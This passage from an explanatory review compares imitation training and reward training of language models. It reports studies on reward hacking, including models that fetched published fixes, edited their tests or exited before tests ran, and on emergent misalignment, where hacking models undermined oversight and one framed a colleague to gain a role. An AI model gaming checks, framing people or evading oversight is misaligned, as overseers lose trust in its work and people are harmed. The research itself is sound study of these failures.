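A developer can also use rewards to make a model follow human behaviour more closely. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained models to predict how people choose between two options that involve money. In one problem, people choose between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with a 90% chance and $92 with a 10% chance. The gamble pays $31.70 on average, but some people prefer the $27.

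The researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 13,102 such problems. One copy learned by ordinary SFT, and another by a version of SFT that counts only the tokens giving people's choices, as Centaur's training did. A third learned by GRPO, with this main reward:

$$R = 1 - |\text{predicted share choosing option B} - \text{actual share}|$$

If 71% of people chose option B and the model predicted 60%, it earned 0.89. A prediction with impossible numbers earned nothing.

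On 1,462 new problems, the mean squared errors were 0.0144 for ordinary SFT, 0.0155 for the Centaur method and 0.0148 for GRPO. These differences were not statistically significant, and predictions from all three methods were typically off by about 12 percentage points. GRPO needed far more computation because the model wrote 12 attempts at each problem.

Rewards train a model towards whatever the developer scores, so they don't necessarily make it behave less like people. Here the developer scored agreement with human choices. The reward-trained model also wrote out reasons, most often the average payoffs and people's dislike of risk. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary player who always took the higher average payoff, the model's reasoning shifted to comparing averages.

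The result depended on the starting model. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, GRPO did clearly worse than both kinds of SFT, and the model failed to work out the average payoffs in its traces. SFT brought Gemma to about the same accuracy as Qwen.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models to forecast people's choices, which is different from choosing as people do. Yudkowsky's actress could describe what a nervous gambler would do without being nervous herself. Similarly, a model that can predict people's bets might place quite different bets itself.

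### Whether reasoning models draw the expected conclusions

People who work with a model also need to know what it will infer from what they tell it. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave models 200 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Textbook logic and everyday sense agree on 80 of the arguments and conflict on the other 120.

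For example, people told "You may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake, although this doesn't follow in standard logic. "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie" does follow from "You are obliged to tell the truth", though the inference sounds absurd.

The table shows how often the ordinary and reasoning versions of each of two models, OLMo and Qwen3, gave the everyday answer. Both versions of each model come from the same base model. The researchers asked the ordinary versions to reason step by step.

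| Type of argument | OLMo, ordinary | OLMo, reasoning | Qwen3, ordinary | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and everyday sense agree | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Valid in logic but odd to people | 42.5% | 22.5% | 66.7% | 2.5% |
| Invalid in logic but natural to people | 47.9% | 34.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% |

One problem gave the Qwen3 reasoning model the premise that the Eiffel Tower isn't in London. The model accepted the conclusion that if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. It reached this answer by rewriting "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", the textbook definition of a conditional.

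On arguments that are valid but odd, the Qwen3 reasoning model followed textbook logic almost every time. An observer who knew that it did this could predict its answers better than those of the ordinary version, though the answers would surprise most users who aren't logicians.

Users can partly change the habit with instructions. Ozeki and colleagues tested models on arguments where logic and everyday sense conflict, scoring them from 1 (always follows logic) to −1 (always follows everyday sense). When asked for the conclusion people would naturally draw, the OLMo reasoning model dropped from 0.36 to −0.50, below the ordinary version's score of −0.37 under the same instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped from 0.75 to only about zero.

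The everyday answers came from the literature on logic and language, and the researchers haven't yet checked them with large numbers of people. Developers commonly use both SFT and rewards to produce reasoning models, so the comparison can't show which one caused the preference for formal logic. The choice of training problems may matter more than either method.

Reasoning models don't consistently do better than ordinary models at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from the same series. The reasoning models did clearly better on one test, but on another the ordinary model scored higher in every pair.

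### Rewards that miss the point

Odd inferences are a mild surprise compared with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking, much as Ought did, to the way training compresses the many things people want into a single score or a pass-or-fail check.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives examples from software repair. The model was supposed to work out a repair from a bug report and a copy of the program, and the reward depended on passing tests. In one case it wrote that it would look for a more recent fix online, then installed a published version of the program and read its source code. In other attempts it downloaded files that already contained the repair.

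The developers removed such leaks and had another AI agent search for more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any of the training environments. A more capable model might still find exploits that this agent missed.

Past good behaviour is a weak guide to later behaviour when a model can exploit the way its work is checked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could change both their program and the tests that checked it. Models that could solve the arithmetic puzzles properly stopped doing so and used the easy exploit instead. An observer who had seen only their early, honest solutions would have expected them to keep solving the puzzles honestly.

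Learned reward models have the same weakness. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, keeping the better and worse answers similar in length so that it wouldn't simply favour long replies. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising during training while the model's results on Codeforces programming problems fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving.

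### Misbehaviour that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tests can lead to broader misbehaviour. Its researchers told models about certain hacks, either in the prompt or through artificial documents, and then trained them with rewards on coding tasks where the hacks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

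Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training based on human preferences, and "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. A model told this still learns to hack, but it no longer learns to associate hacking with breaking rules in general.

Outsiders don't have Anthropic's models or training environments, so two groups rebuilt the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at AISI trained four models from the OLMo and gpt-oss families for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs.

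Other misbehaviour followed much less reliably. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. After learning about the hacks from documents, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model framed the colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. The larger gpt-oss model changed little in one version of the experiment and behaved better in another. OLMo also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when the hacks were disabled, so hacking may not explain the whole effect.

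Golechha and colleagues also noticed that some models tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning and then hacked anyway. This happened more often with a stronger KL penalty, which holds a model closer to its starting point. Such a penalty may therefore keep a model's reasoning looking normal even when the model hacks.

Jose and Stastny found that hacking spread to other misbehaviour more consistently in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time and scored higher on a combined measure of misbehaviour. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. With inoculation prompting, the models hacked but otherwise behaved about as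 well as those that had never learned to hack.

They then tried to inoculate a model with about 56,000 artificial documents saying that hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. The model seemed convinced and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated view of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would change its behaviour.

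Inoculation prompting isn't a settled remedy either, since the AISI team found no measurable benefit from it. Both groups also made hacking unusually easy to learn, so their results show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### What imitation contributes to the risk

Researchers first described emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned with SFT, which uses no rewards. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that didn't mention the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. A narrow fault in the examples can therefore affect behaviour on unrelated tasks, much as a narrow fault in the reward does.

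Imitation does let developers inspect the examples before training starts, whereas they may discover a flaw in a reward only after a model has exploited it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists SFT's link to observable data among its strengths and says it reduces the risk of erratic behaviour. It also warns that errors and inconsistencies in the data can pass into the model, and that narrow or biased data can leave it weak in new situations. Inspection can also miss errors, such as the stray 3 in the party problem, which still got into GSM8K.

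Some human errors come from habits of thought rather than slips. In the card-sorting task, people often keep using the old rule for a while after it changes, and a model trained to match them learns to do the same. A supervisor who knows about this habit can watch for it, which is the benefit supporters of human-like reasoning want. But the model still sorts the cards wrongly, so a familiar error is useful only if a person is there to catch it.

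Imitation also gives less control over cases that the examples don't cover, as the weak results on unfamiliar tasks showed. Rmus and colleagues point out that errors can compound even on a familiar task, so a whole session may not look human even if each choice in it does.

### Where direct comparisons are missing

None of these studies trained one copy of a model on human-written reasoning and another on outcome rewards, then compared how they behaved on new tasks. Rmus and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zhu and colleagues used both methods on the same model, but their SFT copies wrote no reasoning and their reward was based on human choices. The reward-hacking experiments compared models that hacked with models that didn't, but included no copy trained on honest human solutions to the same problems.

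The studies also measured how closely models resemble people or how badly they behave, not how well people can predict them. Researchers could test predictability by showing people examples of each model's past behaviour and asking them to forecast what it will do next. Human-like models might be easier to predict on ordinary tasks, but not necessarily on all tasks. For example, if an observer knows that a reward-trained model can pass by skipping the tests, the safest forecast is that it will skip them.
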